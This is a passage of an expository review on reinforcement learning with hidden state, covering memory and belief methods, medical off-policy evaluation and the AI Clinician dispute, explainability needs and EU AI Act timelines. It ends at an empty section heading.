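The methods so far don't specify what the network's memory should represent. A designer can instead train it to behave like a belief. In *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Igl and colleagues (2018) have the agent learn a model of its surroundings and keep a set of weighted guesses about the hidden state. At each step, the agent uses the model to update every guess, then gives more weight to those that predicted the new observation well. This imitates the predict-and-correct update of an exact belief, but the agent has to learn the model as well and process many guesses. The belief can be no better than the learned model, and it may include details that don't matter. In one of the tasks of Li and colleagues, the robot had to handle an object with one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass never changed the expert's choice of action, so the behaviour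 required no information about it. Networks that had to identify the mass still stored up to 8.7 bits of information about it during the grasp.

If the designer has a correct model, the agent can calculate its belief exactly. It stores one probability for each possible state, and the work per update is proportional to the square of the number of states. The simulated network attack of Chattopadhayay and Halder has six machines, each either vulnerable or not, so there are 64 states and about 4,000 multiplications per update. Twenty machines would mean about a million states and a trillion multiplications per update, unless most transitions were impossible and the program could skip them.

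Chattopadhayay and Halder also compared an exact belief with one that the language model GPT-4o kept in words. On the tiger problem, the model with the exact belief listened 1.45 times on average and chose the right door in 95 percent of 40 episodes. With the belief in words, it always opened a door without listening and was right in 80 percent of episodes, the same rate as a version with no belief.

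The rest of their evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. On the network attack, the margins of error of all three methods overlapped, so they didn't establish a higher return there. They ran only three of the six planned comparison methods because they lacked money, and they found no suitable pairs of histories for measuring consistency on the tiger problem.

### Language models that write their own memory

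A language-model agent on a long task can't keep rereading everything it has done, so many such agents write a summary, add to it at each turn and discard the original text. The summary then takes the place of the belief state, and the agent loses any information left out of it.

Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train the model to write clearer summaries. At each turn they ask it what progress it has made and what it still needs to know, and they measure how spread out its predicted words are. A wide spread suggests an unclear summary and lowers the reward. They tested this on questions that require facts from several documents, buried in irrelevant text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

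| Model | 7,000 tokens | 896,000 | 1.75 million | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary (QwenLong-L1-32B) | 72.7 | 11.7 | – | – |
| Summary, reward for the answer only (14B) | 80.5 | 75.8 | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| Summary, extra reward for clarity (14B) | 82.2 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 76.5 |

Most of the benefit on long texts comes from having a summary at all. The reward for clarity adds about 1 to 5 points in the columns shown. It measures only how certain the model is, so a clear summary can still be wrong.

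An agent that acts on a wrong summary may never see the evidence that would correct it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries an online service, gets no reply and notes that the service has failed. The agent then avoids the service, so it never finds out that the problem was temporary. The paper's system stores several explanations, each with a number for how well the evidence supports it. New support of strength Δ raises that number from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a limit of 0.99, so two pieces of evidence with a strength of 0.5 would give 0.75. Liao and colleagues report that the system had the best average results on a test of long conversations and one of household tasks. Its numbers aren't a belief in the strict sense, because they don't have to add up to 1 and the system doesn't apply Bayes' rule.

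### Training with information the finished policy won't have

A simulator contains the full state, so designers can use that state in training even if the finished policy will never have access to it. One way is to give it to the critic, a network that estimates returns during training to help improve the policy. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) gave the critic the simulator's state and the policy only camera images. The robot does not need the critic after training.

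The critic should see the agent's history as well as the state. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) shows that a critic with the state alone can give wrong estimates for a policy with memory. If the tiger is on the left, the state is the same for an agent that has heard two growls from the left and an agent that has heard nothing, but only the first is about to gain 10 points.

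A more direct method is to train a teacher that observes the full state, then train a student to copy the teacher's actions using only its own observations. The student learns quickly because it gets the correct action at every step instead of a delayed reward.

Copying a teacher that sees more than the student goes wrong when the right action is to gather information the teacher already has. A teacher that can see the tiger never listens. It opens the safe door immediately and gains 10 points every round. The student, which has heard nothing, sees the teacher open the left door half the time and the right door the other half. The closest it can come to copying this is to open a door at random, which scores −45 on average. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because none of them includes listening. Similarly, a driving teacher that sees through parked trucks would have no reason to creep forward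 for a better view. An agent that learns from rewards can discover that listening first raises its score. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs et al., 2021) reduces the weight on imitation wherever the student can't reproduce the teacher's choice, so that the student learns mainly from reward there.

Copying works much better if the agent's ordinary actions reveal the hidden facts. A robot finds out that the ground is slippery by walking on it, so the student needs memory but no new behaviour.

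Even a teacher with no extra information can be hard to copy. Li and colleagues trained compact memories to match the internal state of a teacher that could look back over its full history, and only 3 of 40 runs succeeded. When they trained the memories to predict the expert's future actions instead, 36 runs succeeded. Their explanation is that the teacher can look up an old cue when it needs it, so its internal state doesn't have to contain the cue in the meantime.

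### Randomising the simulator

No simulator exactly matches the friction, weights and delays of the real machine. Domain randomisation varies these values between training episodes, in the hope that the range will cover the real machine. A policy without memory has to use one compromise for all of them, while a policy with memory can infer the current values from what has happened so far in the episode. Peng and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a recurrent policy this way to push an object with a robot arm, then ran it on a real arm without further training.

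Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a more cautious alternative, which trains the policy for the worst case in a set of possible transition functions. Such a policy would treat every pump as worn. Neither method protects against a difference the designer didn't think to include, and widening the range slows learning.

### Systems that worked despite hidden state

If partial observability prevented deployment in general, none of the following systems should have worked outside a simulator.

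ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that advise pilots to climb or descend. It has only noisy measurements of the other aircraft and can't know what its pilot will do. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how its designers dealt with this. They wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and had a computer work backwards through it to build a table of the expected penalty for each piece of advice in each state. In flight, the system assigns probabilities to the states the other aircraft might be in, uses them to average the penalties in the table, and gives the advice with the lowest average. Its policy was computed from the model rather than learned by trial and error. RTCA, an American body that sets aviation standards, published the standard for the large-aircraft version in 2018.

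Averaging in this way treats the uncertainty as if it will disappear after the next step, so the system never gives advice to gather information. This approach would fail in the tiger problem, but the limitation matters much less in flight, where new measurements arrive about once a second whatever the pilot does.

Loon, an Alphabet company that closed in 2021 for commercial reasons, provided internet access from stratospheric balloons, which it steered by moving them up or down into winds that blew the right way. A balloon can measure the wind only where it is. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned policy for steering them. A statistical model written by engineers combined the balloon's measurements with weather forecasts to estimate the wind at other heights, and gave the policy both the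 estimates and their uncertainty, which together were something close to a belief. The team trained the policy in simulation and tested it for 39 days over the Pacific, where it did better than Loon's previous controller. Tao and colleagues cite this system as one whose designers got around partial observability with features made by hand for the task.

Legged robots rely more heavily on learning. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a teacher that knew the shape and friction of the simulated ground. They then trained a student to imitate it using only a history of readings from the robot's own body, with no camera. The student controlled a real four-legged robot as it walked through mud, snow and rubble. In *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots*, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network to estimate the effects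 of friction, load and similar factors from the robot's recent movements.

These cases show that hidden state does not always prevent deployment. But the designers knew in advance what was hidden and could simulate it, and the systems kept receiving evidence about it during normal operation. An agent's task is much harder if nobody has identified the hidden factor, or if learning about it requires an action that lowers the agent's reward.

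### What the memory means

Some of these remedies are much easier to inspect than others. Each number in an exact belief has a label, as in "tiger on the left: 0.97". An engineer can look up any state in the ACAS X table and read the score for each piece of advice. A recurrent network's memory has no such labels, and a fact such as "a van is behind the trucks" may be spread across many entries.

An inspector also cannot assume that the memory affects decisions only where it should. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that in the fully visible versions of their games, value estimates depended on frames from throughout the episode, even though the latest frame contained all the relevant information. Unfamiliar events could also contaminate the memory and change the agent's actions much later.

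Some of the memory may be stored where an inspector doesn't look. When Li and colleagues read out a simplified version of one network's memory, they found 1.06 bits, although the task required 2, because the rest of the history was in a part they hadn't measured. They also warn that a robot can store information in the position of its arm. Written summaries are readable but may not accurately explain why the model acted. Researchers can sometimes group a network's memory into a few states that people can label, though the training results above suggest that a memory designed to be that small from the start would be harder to learn.

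## Hidden causes in recorded data: the case of medical treatment

The balloons and legged robots of the previous section learned in simulators, where an agent can fail repeatedly without doing harm. Doctors have no comparable simulator of a critically ill patient, and it would be unethical to let an untrained agent experiment on real ones. Researchers therefore train treatment policies on hospital records, which contain doctors' decisions and what happened to their patients. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 246 articles on reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes the advantages of this approach but questions whether a policy that seems to beat existing practice in old data makes better decisions or only imitates flawed ones in a complicated way.

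The doctors could also see more than the records contain. Suppose a doctor notices that a patient looks gravely ill, gives a drug for that reason and writes down only the drug. The severity of the illness affects both the recorded action and the outcome, but a learner can't see it in the records. Such a factor is called a *hidden confounder*.

### A good drug that looks harmful

In an invented example, half of 200 patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. The drug cuts the death rate from 50 to 40 percent in severe cases and from 10 to 5 percent in mild ones.

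| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Mild, treated | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| All treated | 100 | 33 | 33% |
| All untreated | 100 | 18 | 18% |

If the hospital didn't record severity, a learner has only the last two rows, in which the drug appears to nearly double the risk of death. It would learn to withhold the drug from everyone. It would predict 36 deaths among the next 200 patients, but 60 would die. There were 51 deaths under the doctors' own practice, and there would be 45 if everyone received the drug.

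More data would not help. As with the memoryless agent in the tiger problem, it would only make a misleading average more precise.

The records mislead because doctors chose the treatment using information that the learner lacks. If an agent gave the drug to patients at random, 22.5 percent of treated patients and 30 percent of untreated patients would die, so the agent would learn to give the drug even without knowing how ill each patient was. A randomised trial avoids the problem in the same way, by making the choice of treatment independent of how ill the patient is.

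Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) give a real example of confounding in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. Severely ill patients with sepsis may receive fluids earlier than healthier patients and still do worse, which can make early fluids look harmful. They add that the problem is much harder with a sequence of decisions than with one, because a confounder can distort a treatment's apparent long-term effects as well as its short-term ones.

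The memory described in the previous section helps only if the records contain some trace of the missing fact. A fall in blood pressure over the past day may reveal how ill a patient is, but a doctor's impression of the patient's breathing may never be recorded. Recorded entries can also mislead. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that an entry for a drug may mean that a doctor ordered it, not that the patient received it. A missing entry may reflect how closely doctors were watching the patient, and software that fills in the gap can erase that information.

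### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Before a hospital tries a learned policy, someone has to estimate how well it would do, using data from patients whom doctors treated in their own way. This is *off-policy evaluation*. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would. For patient i, with T decisions, the weight is

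ρᵢ = ∏ₜ₌₁ᵀ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

and the estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the returns:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ Gᵢ

Here π is the new policy, μ is the doctors' policy, sₜ is the recorded state, Gᵢ is the return for patient i and n is the number of patients. The estimate is correct on average if doctors sometimes took each action that the new policy would take, and if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both their choices and the outcome.

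Even when both conditions hold, the estimate can be very unreliable. Suppose each patient needs ten decisions, and at each one the new policy always takes an action that doctors took half the time. The ratio is 2 at every step, so a record that matches the policy at all ten decisions gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and any other record gets 0. In a database of 4,096 patients, only about four would count. If one of the four died, the estimated death rate would be 25 percent, and if two died, it would be 50 percent.

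Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a sepsis policy on real data from 3,855 patients and found that the effective sample size was only a few dozen. They conclude that records are most reliable for refining what doctors already do, since a policy close to current practice agrees with more of the records. Weighted importance sampling, a common variant of importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias, and it doesn't make up for a lack of patients who received the new treatment.

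The doctors' policy μ is another source of error. Doctors don't record the probability that they would have chosen each treatment, so researchers must estimate it with a separate model. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) reports that better calibrated estimates lead to better estimates of the new policy's value. Small errors compound with each step. If the model estimates each probability as 0.4 instead of 0.5, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5, and after ten steps the weight is about 9,537 instead of 1,024.

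Importance sampling doesn't remove hidden confounding either. In the invented example, doctors left half of all patients untreated, so when importance sampling is used to evaluate the policy "never give the drug", it gives each untreated patient a weight of 2. The estimated death rate is 2 × 18/200, or 18 percent, the same wrong answer as before. If the hospital had recorded severity, each untreated severe patient would get a weight of 5 and each untreated mild patient a weight of 1.25. The estimate would then be (5 × 10 + 1.25 × 8)/200, or 30 percent, which is correct.

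### What more advanced methods can repair

A *doubly robust* estimator combines importance sampling with a model that predicts outcomes. It starts with the model's prediction for each patient under the new policy, then uses the weighted records to correct the model's average error. If the records contain all the confounders, the estimate is right on average as long as either the outcome model or the estimate of the doctors' policy is right. It also tends to vary less than an estimate from importance sampling alone.

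If the records omit severity, both parts can fit them perfectly and still give the wrong answer. The outcome model predicts that 18 percent of untreated patients will die, and 18 percent of the untreated patients in the records did die, so the correction is zero. Zhao warns researchers not to treat agreement between estimators as proof, since the estimators may share the same false assumption.

*Conservative* offline learning addresses a different error. A learning algorithm may assign a high Q to an action that doctors almost never took, because the data contain little to contradict it. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of such actions, which keeps the policy closer to what the records cover. This is a sensible precaution against wild recommendations, but it would not help in the invented example. There, 100 patients received the drug and 100 did not, so the data cover both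 choices well and the algorithm would still withhold the drug. Zhao writes that such methods "cannot repair unidentified causal effects".

Researchers can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reverse their result. This is especially useful if the required strength is implausible, but they can't tell from the same records whether such a confounder exists.

### The AI Clinician

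The best-known treatment policy learned from records is for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, which raises blood pressure. The best doses and timing are uncertain, and practice varies widely. Matthieu Komorowski of Imperial College London and his colleagues built the AI Clinician to recommend doses, and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018).

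The study used 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, 80 percent of them for training. Each patient's data covered up to 72 hours, divided into four-hour steps, with 48 variables such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group became a state. Each action combined one of five dose levels for fluids with one of five for vasopressors, giving 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

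The team then counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and calculated the best policy for the resulting MDP. They acknowledged that the data only partly represent a patient's true condition and that a POMDP would have been another way to model the problem. The policy chooses doses based only on the current state.

They repeated the process 500 times with different groupings and kept the policy with the best lower confidence bound under weighted importance sampling. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. The median estimated return was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Under its policy, patients would have received vasopressor 30 percent of the time instead of 17 percent.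 Mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones. Imperial announced the work under the title *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

If we ignore the discount, the two returns correspond to death rates of about 8 and 22 percent. This conversion is rough, since 16.4 percent of these patients died in hospital. A drop close to that size would be extraordinary for new doses of two old treatments. According to the 2018 paper, all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had failed.

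The finding about matching doses is also weak evidence of benefit. Doctors may depart furthest from the usual doses when a patient is doing badly for reasons the 48 variables don't capture. Those patients would die more often whether or not the unusual dose was a mistake.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The most detailed criticism came from Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They started with an odd result in the original paper, where a policy that never gave anyone fluids or vasopressors had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 versions. They took this as a sign that the model or the evaluation was flawed.

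Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that when importance sampling evaluates this no-treatment policy, it discards patients who received either treatment, so the score reflects only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias did not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends vasopressors more often than doctors give them. Their reply answers the charge that the AI Clinician had learned to do nothing, but it also confirms that the evaluation method behind its high score can rank a very poor policy above the doctors by leaving out the sickest patients.

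Jeter and colleagues made a related objection about patients who die despite good care. Their deaths count against the doctors, but have almost no effect on the AI Clinician's score if it would have treated them differently. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method ignores disagreements regardless of whether the doctor or the AI was right, and that they saw no sign of a bias towards healthier patients. They also pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time. That threshold still allows large weights, because an action that doctors take 5 percent of the time has a ratio of about 20, so a patient with two such decisions gets a weight of around 400.

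The critics had also asked how well the model's transition probabilities fit the data. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy and got a death rate of 22.47 percent, against 22.5 percent in the data. But even a badly confounded model can reproduce what happened under the doctors' policy. In the invented example, a model without severity would predict exactly the right death rate under that policy, 25.5 percent. It would fail only when used to predict the effect of a different policy.

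Other criticisms concerned the way the team had set up the problem:

- Blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours. If a doctor gives a vasopressor in between, the summary may show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug, and the AI Clinician could learn to give it to such patients. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.
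- The reward depends only on survival, so the policy gets no direct feedback about blood pressure. The team defended this choice with evidence that treatments which improve short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival.
- Jeter and colleagues built their own version from 5,366 patients and showed a case in which it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. The reply was that this was a different model trained on a much narrower group, since every patient in it had received both treatments. The patient's own doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, probably for some reason that the data didn't show.

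The original team was right that one patient and a different model are weak evidence about the AI Clinician. But their explanation for the odd case is a hidden factor that influenced treatment, and such factors make the records hard to learn from.

The two groups also disagreed about whether the policy was interpretable. The 2018 paper had ranked the variables that best predicted when the policy would recommend a drug, and concluded that its decisions were clinically interpretable. Jeter and colleagues objected that such a ranking covers all patients together and doesn't explain any single dose. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the ranking doesn't explain decisions for individual patients, but defended it as an overview.

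In their reply, they also corrected a possible misreading of the finding about matching doses. The original graph averaged the difference between actual and recommended doses over a patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

Komorowski and colleagues said that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed testing on current patients. That is a reasonable description of a proof of concept, though much more cautious than the press announcement.

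### Tests with current patients

Imperial later took the AI Clinician into hospitals in two stages. Veeva's trial listing *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes the first as "shadow mode", in which off-duty doctors reviewed the system's advice and the doctors on duty didn't receive it. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the second stage, a plan to run the system in real time at the bedside in four London intensive care units.

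Shadow mode can show whether the software works with live data and whether its advice looks dangerous to an experienced doctor, but not whether the advice saves lives, because nobody acts on it. The second stage was meant to find out whether doctors would accept the tool and whether a later clinical trial was feasible. Acceptance is a concern, since *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that critics faulted the AI Clinician for often departing from bedside doctors' best understanding.

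Newer work on sepsis still relies on old records. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used conservative Q-learning to choose steroid doses, training on one American database and validating on another. Validating on a second database can reveal a policy that works only in the hospital where it was trained, but it helps much less with confounding, because doctors in both places probably give steroids to sicker patients.

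*Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* avoids estimating treatment effects. In this study, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the records of 950 patients. The model starts with a one-line summary, requests further facts and then recommends a first treatment. A second language model scores it on the information it gathered, its reasoning and how well its recommendation matches the oncologist's plan. The trained model scored 18.8 percent higher than GPT-5.2, a larger general-purpose model. Because no patient's condition changes in this environment and the reward doesn't depend on survival, the model can learn to plan more like the oncologists but can't learn whether their treatments were the best ones.

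There is more evidence from current patients for insulin dosing, which is easier to study because doctors can measure blood glucose several times a day instead of waiting 90 days to measure survival. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes RL-DITR, a system that learns doses by interacting with a model of the patient. After tests in simulation and comparisons with doctors, the researchers tried it on 16 patients with type 2 diabetes. Average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and no patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the policy from that of closer attention or other changes in care.

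Another insulin system, GLUCOSE, is for patients recovering from heart surgery. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports an estimated reward of 0.0 for GLUCOSE in the internal test, against −1.29 for doctors. In a separate group of 649 patients, the figures were −0.63 and −1.02, so its advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. Reviewers also judged its doses to be at least comparable to those of senior doctors. These results are encouraging, but none of them measures what happens to patients who receive the recommended doses.

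Insulin software has been tested in randomised trials. Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a 2025 trial of a system called iNCDSS in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Patients dosed by the system spent 76.4 percent of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6 percent for those dosed by doctors. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. The researchers had decided in advance that a shortfall of less than 6 points would count as "not inferior". The system met that standard, but the trial did not show that it was better than the doctors. EMJ's *Is AI Safe and Effective in T2D Insulin Titration?* adds that the trial lasted only five days and involved patients whose diabetes was fairly well controlled, and AJMC (2025) notes that all the hospitals were in China.

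The iNCDSS result is good evidence that software can help with insulin dosing, but such software doesn't have to use reinforcement learning. *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (UVA School of Medicine, 2026) reports a 16-week randomised trial of a dosing algorithm that the university does not present as reinforcement learning. A trial of either system is therefore evidence for learned policies only to the extent that a learned policy chose the doses.

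### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy in six steps, which he calls rungs:

1. *Formulation*: do the states, actions and rewards make medical sense?
2. *Identification*: can the records support the comparison, given confounding and missing data?
3. *Estimation*: does the policy improve expected outcomes according to several methods?
4. *Stress testing*: does the result survive changes in patients, practice and assumptions?
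5. *Prospective study*: does the policy help when people use it in current care?
6. *Lifecycle*: does the benefit last after deployment?

Zhao doesn't grade the individual systems in this way, but his definitions suggest the following placements.

| System | Furthest rung with some evidence | Main question still open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | Prospective study, in shadow mode | Whether following its advice improves survival |
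| Steroid policy for sepsis | Estimation, with a second database | Whether confounding explains the apparent benefit |
| Colon cancer agent | Formulation | Whether its recommendations help patients |
| GLUCOSE | Stress testing, in part | Whether it works in live care |
| RL-DITR | Prospective study, with 16 patients | Whether it does better than ordinary care |

The table shows why a system can't be judged only by the furthest rung it has reached. The AI Clinician reached hospitals while its second rung was still in dispute. A large randomised trial could settle whether it helps patients even if the original estimate was badly confounded, because random assignment doesn't depend on the old records. The lower rungs still matter because they help an ethics committee decide whether the policy is promising enough to risk testing on people.

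Outside intensive care, Zhao finds that studies of health apps more often use randomisation. In a *micro-randomised* trial, an app decides at random, many times for each person, whether to send a message such as a reminder to walk. The researchers know the exact probability of every action, so they don't have to estimate μ, and no hidden fact about the person can influence the choice. However, these trials often measure whether someone walked in the next hour or so, which may have little to do with their health a year later.

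Zhao concludes that the field has many policies but little evidence from their use in care. This is an informed judgement from a narrative review of selected literature through 2025, not a systematic count. The systems described above are consistent with it, but they are only a small sample.

In a trial, doctors may follow the policy's advice, change it or ignore it, so patients' outcomes depend on both the doctors and the software. If doctors override most recommendations, a disappointing result is weak evidence of how well the policy's doses would have worked.

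Deployment can also make the next policy harder to learn, because the new records come from doctors who followed the current policy's advice. If every doctor in the invented example stopped giving the drug, the new records would contain no treated patients, and nobody could learn from them that the drug works.

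## Why operators and regulators ask for explanations

A doctor deciding whether to give a recommended dose will usually want to know why the policy recommends it. An engineer may ask the same question to look for faults, an investigator to find out what went wrong, and a patient to learn why she received one treatment and not another. An explanation that helps one of them can be useless to the others.

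### What each person needs

An engineer checking a policy before release has time and technical knowledge, so the explanation can be long and difficult. But it must cover many situations, including rare ones, and accurately describe how the policy makes decisions. A convincing but false explanation does more harm here than no explanation, because the engineer may stop looking for problems.

The doctor needs an explanation of a single recommendation, and she may have only a minute to read it. The explanation helps only if it makes her better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. If it just persuades her to accept them all, her patients will be treated according to the bad ones too. A list of the information the policy used may be more useful than an argument for the dose, since it could show her that the policy had no information about the patient's laboured breathing. She also needs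 to know the policy's long-term goals, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue are essential to understand when choosing a treatment strategy.

An investigator works after the event and needs records more than descriptions. To replay a decision, she needs the observation, the contents of the agent's memory, the exact version of the policy and any random numbers it used. She can then change one of these at a time and see whether the action changes. For the car that remembers a van behind the trucks, a log of the latest camera image would not be enough, because the same image can lead to opposite actions depending on what the car remembers.

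The person affected by a decision usually has no technical training and no access to the system. She needs the real reasons in plain language, with enough detail to challenge a mistake such as a wrong entry in her file. Reinforcement learning can make these reasons awkward to give, because some agents keep trying out actions to learn their effects. The real reason one customer got a smaller discount than another may be that the company was experimenting.

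### Why a sequence is harder to explain

Early research on explainable AI concentrated on single predictions, such as the label a neural network gives a picture. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, Baier, Keane and colleagues attribute this partly to the priorities of an American defence research programme. They argue that sequences of decisions raise problems that single predictions don't.

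Feature attribution, for example, scores each input for its influence on a decision. For the car at the blocked crossing, it might show that the edge of the parked truck made the car creep forward. It would not show that creeping forward gives the car a better view, or what the car will do if a vehicle then appears, because the scores describe only the current step.

Baier and colleagues distinguish three objects of explanation: the decision sequence and what influenced it, the algorithm that produced the decisions, and the environment as the agent represents it. The distinction matters because the same odd behaviour could have its cause in any of them. The heating agent in Darmstadt, for example, never turned on the second of its two heat-and-power units. There are at least three possible explanations:

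- *Decision sequence*: running one unit for longer may have left the storage tank in a better condition for the evening.
- *Algorithm*: the agent may have tried the second unit too rarely in training to learn what it was worth.
- *Environment*: the simulator may have made the second unit look more expensive than it was.

In the first case, the behaviour might be fine. In the second, the engineers should change the training, and in the third, they should correct the simulator. They could not work out which case they were in from a chart of which sensor readings influenced the agent.

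Long sequences of actions are also hard to explain. The simulated car could take up to 300 actions in a minute, too many to explain individually, so someone has to choose the events that matter. The agent may also change course halfway through, or run into something its model did not include, and people will want that explained too. Baier and colleagues add that the agent could treat explaining as one more action and choose when to do it, since a warning in the middle of an emergency might distract the operator more than it helps. They name partial observability as one of several factors that make a policy harder to communicate, but they don't develop the point. Their paper is an argument based on discussions at a research seminar and contains no experiments.

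### Many methods and no standard test

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. He sorts them first by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action), then by how they explain it. For whole policies, he finds four approaches: making the policy readable, summarising it through selected situations, describing the MDP in terms people understand, and providing visual tools for inspecting the agent.

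Almost 90 of the papers Saulières counted concern readable policies. In 54 of them the agent learns a readable policy directly, and in most of the others researchers train a readable copy of an opaque one, typically a decision tree. The largest group among the 54 is 20 papers on policies that divide a task into subtasks, but only 12 of those focus on interpretability. Saulières included papers because they proposed or used a method, so his counts show what researchers have tried but don't measure whether it works.

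He also reports that the field has no agreed way to classify its methods. For instance, his own scheme has no separate category for the learning algorithm, while an earlier survey by Milani and colleagues has one for the learning process.

The lack of a standard test is a bigger problem than the lack of a standard classification. It is why Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested the other eight obstacles but not explainability. They could turn each of the eight into a change to a simulator, such as a longer delay, and measure how the agent performed. An explanation added after training doesn't change the policy's return. It can only affect the person who reads it. If a policy takes the form of a short program, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out, researchers can measure how well the program performs, but its performance doesn't show whether anybody understands it.

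### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main explanation requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in many products that need outside approval, such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage.

Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who supervise the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on AI outputs (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Awareness alone may not be enough, because a doctor who knows about automation bias can still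 follow a bad recommendation if she has no way to recognise that it is bad. An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly says that people misjudge AI decisions partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result.

Article 86, the *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when an organisation relies on a listed high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If she believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the Annex III purposes other than critical infrastructure, so a patient would have no claim under this article merely because a learned policy in a high-risk medical device had chosen her dose.

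The Act doesn't define "clear and meaningful". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar wording in data protection law, in a case about an automated credit check. It held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, and suggested that a company could describe how different personal data would have changed the result. This kind of contrastive explanation is easier to give for one credit score than for a long series of decisions.

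The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a chapter that the regulation did not postpone, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right in Article 86 until December 2027. The text doesn't settle the question.

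Other changes affect learned controllers in particular:

- Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amended article gives no test for whether retraining a policy on new data is such a change.
- Software that only optimises performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. A controller that only saves energy may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.
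- Machinery, including many robots, moves out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- For civil aviation, officials must take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules about AI safety components.

### Guidance for medical devices and aviation

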